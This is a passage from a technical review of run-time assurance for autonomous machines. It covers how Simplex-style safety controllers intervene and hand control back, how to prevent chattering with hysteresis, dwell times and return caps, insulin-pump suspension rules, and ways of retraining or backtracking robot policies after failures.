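Some designs have no separate return condition, because the decision module checks every command before the machine carries it out. In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) built such a system for a spacecraft that must not point too far from a given direction. They tested it on a laboratory platform, where a person using a joystick acted as the task controller.

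About ten times a second, the software uses reachability analysis to calculate every orientation the craft could reach if it followed the joystick and then the safety controller, allowing for outside forces up to a known limit. If every possible path stays within the pointing limit and ends in a small region the designers have already proved safe, the joystick command goes through. If not, the safety controller acts, and the person regains control as soon as a command passes the test. Each check takes about a millisecond, roughly a hundredth of the time between updates.

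A system can use a look-ahead test and still never hand control back. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) requires the task controller to keep providing a path back to a region where the safety controller is known to work. If it fails once, the system follows the last path that passed the check, and the safety controller then stays in control permanently. The original Simplex has the same one-way switch, which would suit the joystick badly because a person who gives one bad command may still give many good ones afterward.

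The spacecraft still needs a safety controller that somebody has verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement. Their safety controller may be unproven or even wrong, because the decision module checks its plans as well. Each step works as follows:

1. The task controller proposes one command.
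2. The safety controller adds a series of further commands that should keep the system safe after the first one.
3. The decision module simulates the whole series. It accepts the series only if the system would stay safe throughout and could then repeat the last command forever without danger.
4. If the module accepts the series, it stores it in place of the old one. If not, it keeps what remains of the last series that passed.
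5. The system carries out the first command in the stored series, and the process starts again.

An intervention is a step where the new series fails and the system uses an old one. Control returns at the next step where a new series passes. The system stays safe because it starts with a safe series and the module only replaces one safe series with another.

A poor safety controller can still delay the return. If it cannot find a safe way to continue from the task controller's command, the module rejects the series, even if the command itself is good. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the task controller always stays in charge if its commands are recoverable, the safety controller finds a safe series whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe series. Real controllers and checks will often not meet these conditions.

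In one simulation, 12 robots started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed commands ten times, and the robots used their stored series instead. All reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the limit of 1.7.

Another test used simulated F-16s, with collision-avoidance neural networks as the unproven safety controller. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. When a run-time check was applied to each command, with a 1,500-foot separation limit, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The checked version let them pass at 1,600 feet and changed their routes much less, so the task controller did more of the flying.

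The method needs an accurate model and a fast computer. For seven robots with uncertain positions or movements, a check took one or two milliseconds. The flight simulation takes more computation, and on a laptop it ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. One processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions, so a real system would probably need to simulate them in parallel.

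If a check takes too long, the module stops it and continues with the stored series of commands. A slow check therefore delays the return to normal operation but does not endanger the system, as long as the computer still sends those commands on time.

### Does the return condition affect safety?

Phan and colleagues state that the choice of return condition "does not affect safety", and Damare and colleagues give the same reason for using a rule of thumb. They argue that the decision module keeps checking after control is handed back, so if this happens too early, the module will intervene again while the system is still recoverable. A bad return condition would then waste time but cause no accidents.

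This argument holds only if no command can trigger an intervention in a state that permits a return, which is the minimum requirement from the start of the section. In the switching logic of both papers, the module tests the intervention condition only if the task controller was already in charge. At the moment of return it tests only the return condition, so the task controller's first command takes effect unchecked. Phan and colleagues cover this case by imposing the minimum requirement, but the rule that Damare and colleagues use does not guarantee it. If h is barely positive and steady, the rule may permit a return, and the first command could then make h negative before the next check. The second condition protects the limits on individual variables but does not rule out every state from which the safety controller could no longer recover. A simple remedy would be to test the first command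 against the intervention condition before returning control.

The argument also assumes that the model predicts the machine's behaviour well enough for every intervention to come in time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* tested this with a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. The researchers reversed the task controller's steering to imitate a fault. The decision module predicted the robot's position a number of 0.05-second control periods ahead and intervened if the safety controller could not recover from that position.

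In a simulation that matched the model exactly, predicting one period ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. With the same prediction, the robot strayed by up to 3.3 metres in a more realistic simulation with slipping wheels, and the real robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres. Predicting ten periods ahead was enough to stay within the limit in the realistic simulation, but the real robot still exceeded it in some tests. With 15 periods, the real robot stayed within 0.7 metres of the path in every test.

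The return condition had much less influence. The module returned control when a measure of the robot's distance and direction from the path fell below a threshold. In the realistic simulation, the researchers set this threshold at 80%, 90% and 100% of the limit of a small region where they had proved the robot stable. With a ten-period prediction, the average deviation under the safety controller changed by at most 0.07 metres. This supports the claim that the return condition matters little, but only for returns from well inside the safe region, because even the loosest setting was cautious.

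The third assumption is that the safety controller starts on time. In all 34 of SOTER's crashes, the decision module made the right choice, but the safety controller started too late. The proof was correct for a computer that runs its tasks on schedule. A stricter return condition would not have made the safety controller start sooner. A real-time operating system might have, and a longer look-ahead in the intervention test would have allowed for some delay.

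The return condition still affects how often the system has to rely on an intervention, which matters for safety unless every intervention works. If each one has a 1% chance of coming too late, the chance of at least one failure during a mission rises from about 2% with two interventions to nearly 10% with ten. A return condition that lets the task controller keep repeating the same mistake therefore makes an accident more likely, even if each return is safe according to the model. Desai and colleagues did not compare return regions, so their results do not show how many crashes a stricter one would have prevented. Designers who measure how often their interventions come too late can calculate how many interventions per mission would keep the risk acceptable and set the return condition accordingly.

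## Preventing oscillation between safety mode and task mode

A machine can meet its return condition every time and still make no progress. For example, a drone may resume its task, fly toward the same wall and trigger its safety controller again. Engineers call rapid switching between modes "chattering". Slower cycles, which may last minutes or hours, also waste time and are easier to overlook.

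### Why systems switch back and forth

Noisy readings around a single threshold are enough to cause chattering. Suppose a drone's safety controller takes over when the drone is less than 2 metres from a wall and hands control back when it is farther away. If the drone hovers at exactly 2 metres, random errors put about half of the readings on each side of the threshold. With ten checks a second, the mode changes about five times a second even though the drone is not moving. In the log, many periods in one mode last only one or two checks, and a second sensor shows no matching movement.

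A safety controller can also leave the machine at the boundary. If it pushes the drone only as far as the 2-metre limit, the next gust will trigger another intervention. The log then shows small but real movements, and the mode always switches at nearly the same distance. In *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) designed a controller that enters safety mode at the boundary of a safe set, and they call chattering a common problem in designs that switch between modes. To address it, they keep the control signal continuous across the switch, so the motor commands do not jump when the mode changes.

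Sometimes the task controller steers back to the hazard because its plan still leads there. These cycles are usually longer, and in the log each intervention follows the same command or happens at the same place or time of day. Insulin pumps that suspend delivery when blood glucose gets low can show a similar pattern. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement from Italian diabetes associations, advises changing the insulin settings if the suspensions always come at the same time of day or night.

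Delay causes overshoot, so the drone is well past the threshold by the time the safety controller has turned it around, and the switch back to the task controller is also late. In the log, each switch follows the threshold crossing by a roughly constant time. A digital controller always has some delay, because it holds each command until its next update. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) describes chattering of this kind in a safety filter, which adjusts the task controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. A weight in the filter could jump between zero and one within a single time step. The chattering disappeared when the researchers shortened the step, so shortening the step is a useful way to test whether delay is the cause.

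Two safety functions can also conflict. One monitor may move a drone away from a wall, and another may move it back because it is leaving its permitted area. The log then shows two alternating alarms, with little or no time in task mode between them. Widening the margin for one alarm can worsen the oscillation by pushing the drone further into the other alarm's zone. The designer has to rank the two functions or write a safety controller that respects both limits.

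### What the switching costs

Chattering wears out motors, brakes and valves. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists excessive wear among its effects, along with jerky control and poorer performance. Frequent switching also slows the task. If the task controller runs for one second after each return and every recovery takes nine seconds, the machine works only a tenth of the time.

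Switching can even destabilise a machine whose controllers are both stable. A stable controller reduces the machine's deviation from its target in the end, but it may let the deviation grow first. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, describe a stable controller by the inequality

‖x_t‖ ≤ κρ^t‖x₀‖ + βW

Here ‖x_t‖ is the size of the deviation after t steps. The deviation shrinks at a rate set by ρ, which is below 1, while κ, which is at least 1, allows for growth at the start. The last term covers outside disturbances, such as wind.

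Suppose κ is 3, ρ is 0.9 and there are no disturbances. After one step, the deviation may be up to 2.7 times its original size. If the system then switches to another controller with the same κ and ρ, the deviation could grow 2.7 times again. Five switches in a row could multiply it by more than 140, although either controller alone would eventually bring it down to almost nothing. This is the worst case the inequality allows, and most machines will do better. But in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) simulated pairs of stable controllers and found that the system became unstable when it switched between them too often.

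In a Simplex system, timely interventions would stop such growth at the edge of the recoverable region, so the instability would show up as more and more interventions instead of a crash. This fails if interventions come too late, as they did in SOTER's 34 crashes.

### Hysteresis

Hysteresis means using a stricter threshold for leaving safety mode than for entering it. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C works on the same principle.

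The gap between the two thresholds has to be wide compared with the sensor noise. Suppose a drone's distance sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The safety controller takes over below 2 metres and hands control back above 2.10 metres. A drone hovering halfway between the thresholds is 2.5 standard deviations from each, so about 0.6% of readings cross the threshold that changes the mode. At ten checks a second, the mode changes about once every 16 seconds. With a gap of 16 centimetres, it changes about once every 53 minutes.

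Hysteresis also guarantees a minimum time between switches. Eslami and Yu study systems in which an AI agent chooses between controllers according to a score. The agent selects one controller when the score rises to h and the other when it falls to −h. If the score can change by at most M per second, it needs at least

2h / M

seconds to cross the gap. The two thresholds of Phan and colleagues' rover work in a similar way, and gave its task controller about half a second at top speed.

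The return threshold of the delivery robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* is a version of hysteresis that covers several variables at once. If V(x) is the robot's combined measure of distance and direction, the condition is

V(x) ≤ αc

where c marks the edge of a region in which the researchers proved the safety controller stable, and α is a number between 0 and 1. In this robot the intervention boundary lies well outside the region, so there is a gap even without α. The researchers say that other machines may need α to prevent chattering if their recoverable regions are lopsided, presumably because the two boundaries could then nearly touch on one side.

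Hysteresis works best against noise and a safety controller that would otherwise keep the drone hovering at the limit. It only slows the cycle if the task controller keeps steering at the same wall. It can also replace chattering with a permanent stop, because a drone that the safety controller holds at 2 metres will never reach a return threshold of 2.10 metres.

### Dwell time and average dwell time

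A dwell time is the minimum time that the system must stay in one mode before it switches again. Nakamura and colleagues calculate how long it has to be. If a controller stays in charge for τ steps, it multiplies the deviation by at most κρ^τ, apart from disturbances. The deviation shrinks from one switch to the next if this number is below 1, which requires

τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

For κ = 3 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.099 / 0.105, or about 10.4, so the system must stay in each mode for at least 11 steps. After 10 steps the deviation could still be 1.05 times its size at the last switch, but after 11 it is at most 0.94 times that size.

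Meeting the minimum by a small margin may still be unwise. Nakamura and colleagues prove that the deviation always stays within

κ‖x₀‖ + (κ / (1 − κρ^τ) + 1)βW

The factor multiplying βW is about 52 with a dwell time of 11 steps, but below 6 with 20 steps. A system that barely meets the dwell-time condition is therefore stable in theory, but wind or other disturbances could still push it far off target without violating the guarantee.

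The calculation requires knowing how quickly each controller settles. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) covers systems where this isn't known in advance. Its algorithm estimates each mode's behaviour while the system runs and calculates a separate minimum dwell time for each, so a mode that settles quickly can have a shorter minimum than a slow one. The dwell times are meant to keep the expected squared deviation at each switch to at most a set fraction of its value at the previous switch, plus an allowance for noise. The paper gives the example of a doctor who has to give a treatment time to work before trying another.

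A fixed dwell time forbids any two switches in quick succession, which is stricter than stability requires. An average dwell time allows short bursts. It limits the number of switches N in any period of T seconds to

N ≤ N₀ + T / τₐ

where N₀ is the size of the permitted burst and τₐ is the average dwell time. With N₀ = 4 and τₐ = 10 seconds, the system may switch up to ten times in a minute, and several of those switches may come within a second of each other.

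Eslami and Yu require τₐ to be greater than ln ν / γ. Each controller has its own measure of the deviation, which falls at a rate of at least γ while that controller is in charge. At a switch, the new controller's measure may be up to ν times the old one's. In their simulation, γ was 0.609 per second and ν was 2.2, so the limit was 1.30 seconds. The simulated system became unstable near that limit, although the paper gives the observed boundary as 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another. If the higher figure is right, the calculated limit was slightly too short, perhaps because the researchers had only estimated the constants.

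Delay lengthens the required dwell time. With a delay of d seconds, the limit in this simulation becomes

τₐ > ln 2.2 / (0.609 − 2.5d)

A delay of 0.1 seconds raises the minimum dwell time from 1.30 to 2.20 seconds, and a delay of 0.2 seconds raises it to 7.2 seconds. From about 0.24 seconds, no dwell time is long enough for the guarantee to hold. The delay includes sensing, computation and any time an AI agent spends reasoning or waiting for a software tool. Speeding up the decision may therefore improve stability more than a longer dwell time would. Controllers that adapt while they run leave less room for delay.

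### Holding a mode without delaying an intervention

Stable switching requires a minimum time in every mode, but safety interventions must not be delayed. Nakamura and colleagues lock the active controller in place until this dwell time ends, which they can do because they assume that every candidate controller is stable. In a Simplex system, nobody has proved that the task controller is stable. At ten checks a second, an 11-step lock would block interventions for 1.1 seconds, during which a rover moving at 4 metres per second would travel 4.4 metres.

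One solution is to impose the hold only in safety mode, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* does with its minimum time before a return. This can be enough because it limits how often the system switches on average. If safety mode always lasts at least H seconds, but an intervention may interrupt the task controller at any moment, there are at most 2 + 2T/H switches in T seconds, even if every return leads to an immediate intervention. This meets the condition for an average dwell time of H/2. For Eslami and Yu's two controllers, without delay, a hold of just over 2.6 seconds in safety mode would satisfy their formula without blocking any interventions. However, both controllers must be stable on their own. If the task controller is not, no waiting rule can guarantee stability, and the system depends on its interventions.

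A strict return condition can also ensure a minimum time in task mode, which in SOTER is one monitoring period. If the small rover, with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, needed 1.3 seconds between switches, its thresholds would have to be about 1.04 metres apart instead of 0.40. The safety controller could still take over sooner if something moved faster than the model predicted.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction* avoids fixed dwell times by using a common Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function is a measure of deviation that provably keeps falling under a given controller. If the same function falls under every controller, no pattern of switching can make it rise. The robot can therefore return control as soon as the function's value, V(x), is small enough, without waiting for a set time. The robot also has several verified safety controllers. During a recovery, it may switch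 only to one with a shorter guaranteed recovery time, so it cannot switch among them endlessly.

The paper concludes that dwell times are unnecessary once the robot is in the inner region. This holds for the task controller only if V also falls while that controller is active, which nobody has shown for an unverified controller. A task controller with reversed steering would drive V up again after every return, and the certified fallback would keep recovering the robot without ending the cycle.

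Blending the two controllers avoids abrupt switches. The machine follows a weighted average of their commands, and the safety controller's share grows as danger approaches. But two sensible commands can cancel each other out. If the task controller steers left around a tree and the safety controller steers right, the machine may drive straight into it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* rejects blending partly because a blended controller is hard to prove safe.

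### Penalising only the return

Dynamic Simplex, the method behind the planning rule that Luo and colleagues tested with blocked cameras, uses different criteria for entering and leaving safety mode. It enters safety mode based only on expected speed and collision risk at that moment. To decide whether to return to task mode, it scores each option over the next three stretches of road, giving later results less weight, and chooses the one with the best total score.

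The score for a return is

speed − collision risk − 0.5 × switching penalty

The penalty is zero for the first switch. After that, it is the number of switches so far divided by the maximum possible in the simulated period. If six switches are possible, the third has a penalty of 3/6, which lowers the score by 0.25. Luo and colleagues left this term out of the intervention rule because penalizing switches could delay the safety controller. A return decision can also take longer to calculate, since the safety controller is driving in the meantime.

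The comparison rule, which looked only one step ahead, had no such penalty. Each rule was tested in 30 runs on each of four tracks: a busy city centre, a suburb, a freeway, and a tunnel leading into a city. The table gives each rule's average number of returns per run across the tracks and its number of unfinished runs out of 120.

| Camera fault | Returns, one-step rule | Returns, planner | Unfinished, one-step rule | Unfinished, planner |
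|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28 | 1.90 | 3 | 1 |
| Intermittent | 2.95 | 3.45 | 21 | 3 |
| Permanent | 3.60 | 3.35 | 33 | 6 |

Without faults, the planner returned control less often than the one-step rule on every track, and 42% less often overall. With intermittent faults, it returned control slightly more often on every track, but left 3 runs unfinished, compared with 21 for the one-step rule. Crashes cut some of the one-step rule's runs short, which would lower its count. But the planner also returned control more often on the tunnel track, where both rules finished every run, averaging 3.3 returns to the one-step rule's 2.2. The number of returns is therefore a poor measure of a return rule by itself, because a good rule may need to switch more often, and at better moments, when a fault comes and goes.

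The planner's caution made it slower than the one-step rule. With intermittent faults, its median time was 160 seconds in the city centre, compared with 109 for the rule, and 471 seconds on the freeway, compared with 394. Never returning control was no safer in the suburb, where a version with a one-way switch failed all 30 runs in each of the three fault conditions, as did the safety controller driving alone.

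Further tests without sensor faults suggest that the penalty and the look-ahead both matter. Raising the weight of the penalty gradually reduced the number of switches. Removing the penalty while keeping the full weight on speed made the car drive fastest but led to collisions or unfinished runs. More look-ahead also helped. With 100 simulated futures per decision, the car switched an average of 6.25 times per run and had some failures or collisions. With 2,000, it switched an average of 3.33 times and had no failures or collisions, but each decision took 3 seconds instead of 0.38.

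A penalty makes frequent switching less likely but sets no minimum time between switches. Nakamura and colleagues' algorithm had the same limitation. It chooses controllers at random in a way that minimizes the probability of a switch, but the deviation could still have grown without limit, so they added the dwell time. A designer using a planner like Luo and colleagues' could likewise require a minimum time in safety mode.

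### Limiting the number of returns

A machine with a lasting fault can meet every threshold and waiting time and still keep returning to its task and triggering the same safety intervention. A cap on returns ends this cycle. After a set number of interventions within a set time, the system enters a latched stop, which lasts until someone resets it.

The cap works because several interventions in a row rarely happen by chance. Suppose a healthy machine needs another intervention soon after 10% of its returns. Three such returns in a row would happen only once in a thousand times. A machine with reversed steering would need an intervention after every return, so three in a row point strongly to a lasting cause.

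The time window matters as much as the number of interventions allowed. SOTER's drone needed about one successful intervention an hour, so a limit of three for the whole mission would have grounded it after about three hours. If these interventions came independently and at a steady rate, a limit of three within ten minutes would cause a needless stop about once every 70 hours. A limit of three within one minute would cause one about every 6,000 hours, but it would never detect a drone that returned to the same wall every five minutes. A system can use a short window to detect chattering and a longer one, with a higher limit, to detect slow cycles.

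A cap on interventions also limits the danger from those that come too late, because the machine stops after a set number of them. The machine must be able to hold the latched stop, so a drone that reaches the cap should land instead of hovering.

### Insulin pumps that suspend and resume delivery

Insulin pumps have switched between task mode and safety mode in everyday use since 2009. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, so a pump gives them a small basal dose throughout the day and larger doses at meals. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose until the person loses consciousness, while too little can lead to ketoacidosis, which is also life-threatening. Suspending the basal dose protects against low blood glucose but raises the risk of ketoacidosis, so the pump cannot safely stay locked in either mode.

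*Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* (Vettoretti and Facchinetti, 2019) reviews the rules that insulin pumps have used. Medtronic's Paradigm Veo, the first pump to suspend delivery automatically, did so when a glucose sensor under the skin read below the user's chosen limit. If the user did nothing, the pump suspended the basal dose for two hours and then, to prevent ketoacidosis, delivered it for four hours whatever the sensor showed. Users often overruled the pump. About half of the suspensions lasted five minutes or less, and only about 10% ran for the full two hours.

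Later pumps predict low glucose and try to act before it happens. Medtronic's MiniMed 640G lets the user choose a low limit between 50 and 90 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and MiniMed's *Low settings* page for a current pump still gives that range. The 640G suspends insulin delivery if glucose is less than 70 mg/dL above the limit and the pump predicts that it will be less than 20 mg/dL above the limit within 30 minutes. Tandem Diabetes' rival system, Basal-IQ, uses fixed thresholds. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, describes Basal-IQ's rules for suspending and resuming delivery, and Tandem's *basal iq technology* page adds the minimum times. The table uses a low limit of 70 mg/dL for the 640G.

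| Rule | MiniMed 640G | Basal-IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend | Below 140 now and predicted below 90 within 30 minutes | Predicted below 80 within 30 minutes, or below 70 now |
| Resume | At least 90 now and predicted to be at least 110 in 30 minutes | As soon as glucose starts to rise |
| Minimum suspension | 30 minutes | None beyond the 5 minutes between checks |
| Maximum suspension | 2 hours | 2 hours in any 2.5 hours |
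| After the maximum | 4 hours of delivery whatever the sensor shows | No period in which suspension is unavailable |

The 640G combines hysteresis with a dwell time. It resumes insulin delivery only when at least half an hour has passed since the suspension and predicted glucose is at least 20 mg/dL above the threshold for suspending. Basal-IQ has neither safeguard and can turn delivery on and off every five minutes. Such rapid switching would be alarming in a drone but may do little harm in a pump, because insulin injected under the skin takes about an hour to reach its peak in the blood. The body therefore probably responds much as it would to a smaller steady dose.

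Trials led by Bruce Buckingham, also described by Vettoretti and Facchinetti, show that waiting too long to resume insulin can raise glucose. An early system suspended insulin for a fixed 90 minutes. A later one could resume after 30 minutes if glucose was above 80 mg/dL and rising by more than 0.5 mg/dL a minute. This early restart reduced the average peak after a suspension from 158 to 149 mg/dL. Another version predicted glucose 70 minutes ahead, and average morning glucose was 33 mg/dL higher than on nights without it. The team then shortened the prediction to 30 minutes, blocked suspensions at high or suspicious readings and resumed delivery as soon as glucose rose. The morning difference fell to 11 mg/dL, and low glucose occurred on 16% of nights, compared with 30% without the system. Because the team made several changes at once, the improvement cannot be credited to the faster restart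 alone.

The maximum suspension time resolves the conflict between the two dangers by making the pump resume insulin delivery even if glucose is still low. In data from 640G users, the pump resumed by its normal rule after 55% of suspensions, the user intervened in about 34%, and the remaining 11% reached the two-hour limit. Medtronic's *SmartGuard low management suspend quick reference* says the pump sounds an alert at this limit even if the user has turned off other resumption alerts. Suspension is then unavailable, usually for 30 minutes if the user responds to the alert but for up to four hours otherwise. During that time, the user may have to eat something sugary to raise their glucose.

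Repeated suspensions can also result from inaccurate sensor readings. In an analysis of 24 Paradigm Veo users, the pump suspended insulin for two hours more than once in a night on 14 occasions. The next morning, the sensors showed an average of 112 mg/dL, while finger-prick tests showed 239. The investigators attributed these cases to sensor calibration errors. The pumps had repeatedly withheld insulin from people whose glucose was already too high, and a stricter return threshold on the same sensor would have prolonged the suspensions. One of the trial systems also capped suspensions at three hours a night, which limits the harm from a wrong reading even if the error goes undetected.

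## Correcting the cause before the task resumes

Margins and waiting times do not help if the task controller makes the same mistake every time it follows the same plan, and capping the number of returns to normal operation leaves the job unfinished. To finish the job, the designer has to change the plan, the limits on speed or area, the task controller itself, or the state from which it restarts before the next attempt.

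### Changing the plan or the limits

The plan is usually the easiest thing to change. According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, a robot can adjust its next movement and carry on if only that movement is unsafe, but it needs a revised plan before it resumes if the current subtask or the order of the steps no longer fits the situation. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, gives the example of a robot that is carrying a mug when a safety check blocks its path into a restricted area. The robot may be able to rest the mug on a nearby surface. Before it proposes another action, it has to check that the area is clear and the mug is stable, and determine what remains of the job.

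A system that replans after a failure can repeat its old plan. *EMHO* (2026), which improves the software around a robot's planner by studying its past attempts, found that replanning after a failed grasp could produce essentially the same plan or send the gripper back to the same spot. The improved software records each attempt and requires the next plan to differ meaningfully, for example in the grasp point, approach height or estimated position of the object. A drone's planner could apply a similar test and reject any route that passes the same tree at the same speed.

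If there is no better route, the machine may be able to follow the old one more slowly. The small rover described earlier could not resume its task in a corridor 1.5 metres wide, because it needed 0.81 metres of clearance and had only 0.65. Capping its speed at 0.6 metres per second instead of 0.8 would reduce the braking distance from 0.20 to 0.11 metres and the allowance for five steps from 0.40 to 0.30 metres. The rover would then need only 0.62 metres of clearance and could resume. The decision module would have to enforce the cap, because the calculation is valid only if the task controller cannot exceed it.

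### Retraining in shadow mode

If the controller itself is at fault, a new route may only postpone the next intervention. In Neural Simplex, Phan and colleagues retrain the neural network while the safety controller is driving. The network runs in shadow mode, which means that it keeps proposing commands but none of them reach the motors. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It takes the network's proposed command and adds some random noise, so that the training examples cover more possibilities.
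2. It simulates what the machine would have done one step later under that command.
3. It scores the result. For the rover, a command that would have triggered an intervention scores −20,000, and one that would have reached the target scores 10,000. Any other command scores −1 − 20d, where d is the distance to the target in metres.
4. It adds the example to a pool and updates the network. The pool starts with a million examples from the original training, which made the learning more stable.

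Training the network to copy the safety controller would be simpler, but the network might also copy the controller's poor performance. Phan and colleagues also tested replacing each unrecoverable command with a safe one and training the network on the replacement. They used an inverted pendulum and two learning algorithms. After a million training steps, the networks trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained on their own penalised mistakes produced none. This is probably because replacing the bad commands removes them from the training data, so the network gets no signal that they are bad.

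*Real-DRL* (2025) gives the safety controller a larger role in training. When the machine is about to leave a region set aside for safe learning, the safety controller takes over and teaches the learner. The learner regains control once the machine is back inside the region.

In the rover experiment, the 456 runs with an intervention produced about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested several versions of the network without the safety controller, from the same 1,000 starting points. A run ended when the rover reached its target, ran out of time or met the condition for an intervention.

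| Version of the network | Interventions | Targets reached | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| After 20,000 updates | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| After 50,000 updates | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| After 71,000 updates | 8 | 970 | 22 |
| Original plus 3 million steps of ordinary training | 78 | 879 | 43 |

Ordinary training achieved much less, even with over 40 times as many updates. Phan and colleagues explain that retraining concentrates on states near the intervention boundary, where the mistakes happen, while ordinary training starts from random positions. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the results mainly show that the network stopped repeating mistakes in a familiar layout.

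They also say that the decision module can return control "with high confidence" that the network will not repeat its mistakes. The rover's figures do not support this for a single recovery. Each run with an intervention produced about 156 updates on average, and interventions had fallen by only a fifth after 20,000 updates, or roughly 128 such runs. The benefit builds up over hundreds of interventions, so a rover that has just recovered still needs a different route or a lower speed.

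The simulated artificial pancreas improved much faster. Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained its network, and 250 of the first 400 runs needed an intervention, but none of the remaining 9,600 did. When they tested the networks alone, the original reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. They report only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 interventions, because each intervention should have produced at least one update. The original network was so poor that little can be learned from this result about how much retraining would help a competent one.

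Retraining of this kind can only correct mistakes that show up in the simulation. If a loose cable has reversed the steering but the simulated steering still works normally, the same commands will pass in the simulation as before, and somebody has to repair the cable.

### Whether the tests still count

A controller that changes during operation is no longer the one that engineers tested. The usual defence is that safety in a Simplex system depends on the verified safety controller rather than on those tests, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* emphasises. A retrained network is also a software update, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists such updates among the original purposes of Simplex.

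This defence covers only the dangers that the decision module checks for. For example, the artificial pancreas's safety controller can only stop the insulin. If retraining produced a network that gave too little insulin, glucose could rise dangerously without triggering an intervention. The training score penalises high glucose, but nothing enforces an upper limit while the pump is running. A safety controller also does not protect performance. The rover, for instance, ran out of time more often partway through its retraining than before.

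The return condition may not test the retrained network. The rover's clearance check does not, although the pancreas's ten-step simulation does. A designer could keep the last tested version in service, run each retrained version through a fixed set of simulated tests, and install it only if it performs at least as well as the version in service. This would delay the benefit of retraining, but the loss would be small because a single recovery changes the network only slightly.

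### Why a robot may fail after the hazard has gone

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action policy, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Landeg and Tambe (2026) explain in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* that these policies are trained mainly on successful demonstrations, with few examples of recovery. An intervention or a mistake can leave the arm in a position that the training barely covered. The policy may then fail even though the hazard has gone and the job is still possible.

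*FLARE* (2026) gives the example of an arm that misses an object but still moves to where it would normally put the object down. Because the arm is in the position for placing, the policy may continue with that stage although the gripper is empty. The scene is still in order, so the robot only has to try again. If the robot has knocked over a cup, it has to repair the scene first. *Recova* (2026) warns that simply retrying often leaves an obstruction in place. For example, a robot cannot close a box while a pencil lies across the rim.

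Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, collected 2,178 situations in which robot policies had gone wrong by themselves in simulation, and started six policies from those situations. All six lost more than half of their normal success rate. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.6% of one set of tasks from normal starting positions but only 15.6% after a failure. In the largest set of tasks, no policy succeeded when it first had to clear away something that was not part of the task.

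More time or more attempts do not solve the problem. Landeg and Tambe doubled the time limit on a set of long tasks, and success rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that performance kept falling after the initial failure, and suggest that repeated attempts push the robot into increasingly unfamiliar states. Adding human demonstrations of recovery to training raised OpenVLA-OFT's result only slightly, from 15.6% to 17.8%.

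### Going back to a familiar state

Landeg and Tambe leave the policy unchanged and return the arm to an earlier position instead. A small added network estimates the chance that the current attempt will fail. If the estimate gets too high, the software moves the arm back along its recent path and lets the policy try again from there. It reverses the movements the arm actually made rather than those the policy commanded, because an arm pressing against a table may not have moved at all.

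For SmolVLA, the smallest of the three policies tested, a retreat starts when the estimate exceeds 97% and normally ends when it falls below 20%, a form of hysteresis. Each retreat lasts 50 to 150 steps, at least 50 more must pass before the next one, and each attempt allows at most three. On the long tasks, the method raised SmolVLA's success rate from 61.0% to 68.4% and that of another policy, π0-FAST, from 85.3% to 92.4%.

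Needless retreats can lower the success rate of a policy that already works well. The third policy, π0.5, succeeded in 99.2% of one set of short tasks, so turning 1% of those successes into failures would outweigh rescuing every failure. On the long tasks, one version with a lower trigger threshold reduced its success rate from 94.7% to 92.8%. All these tests were in simulation. Retracing the arm's path also does not put displaced objects back.

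People who take over from a robot can follow the same principle. In *RaC* (2025), the operator's screen shows the areas the gripper occupied during the original demonstrations. The operator steers the gripper back to one of these areas before demonstrating the correction.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Familiar Future*, guide the robot with images of the task going well. They use a policy that first generates an image of how the scene should look next, and then the movements to get there. After a failure, the policy would have to generate this image from an unfamiliar view, and the result can be unreliable. Their method avoids this in four steps:

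1. Before the robot moves, the policy generates a series of 12 images, each based on the one before, that show the expected stages of the task.
2. After a failure, the software takes up to five of these images as candidates: the one for the current stage, the one before it, and those one, two and four stages ahead.
3. A small network called the selector picks the candidate most likely to lead to success. Shin and colleagues trained it on 400 simulated failures, in each of which they had tried every candidate.
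4. The policy generates movements towards the chosen image for five short sequences of actions, and then goes back to generating its own images.

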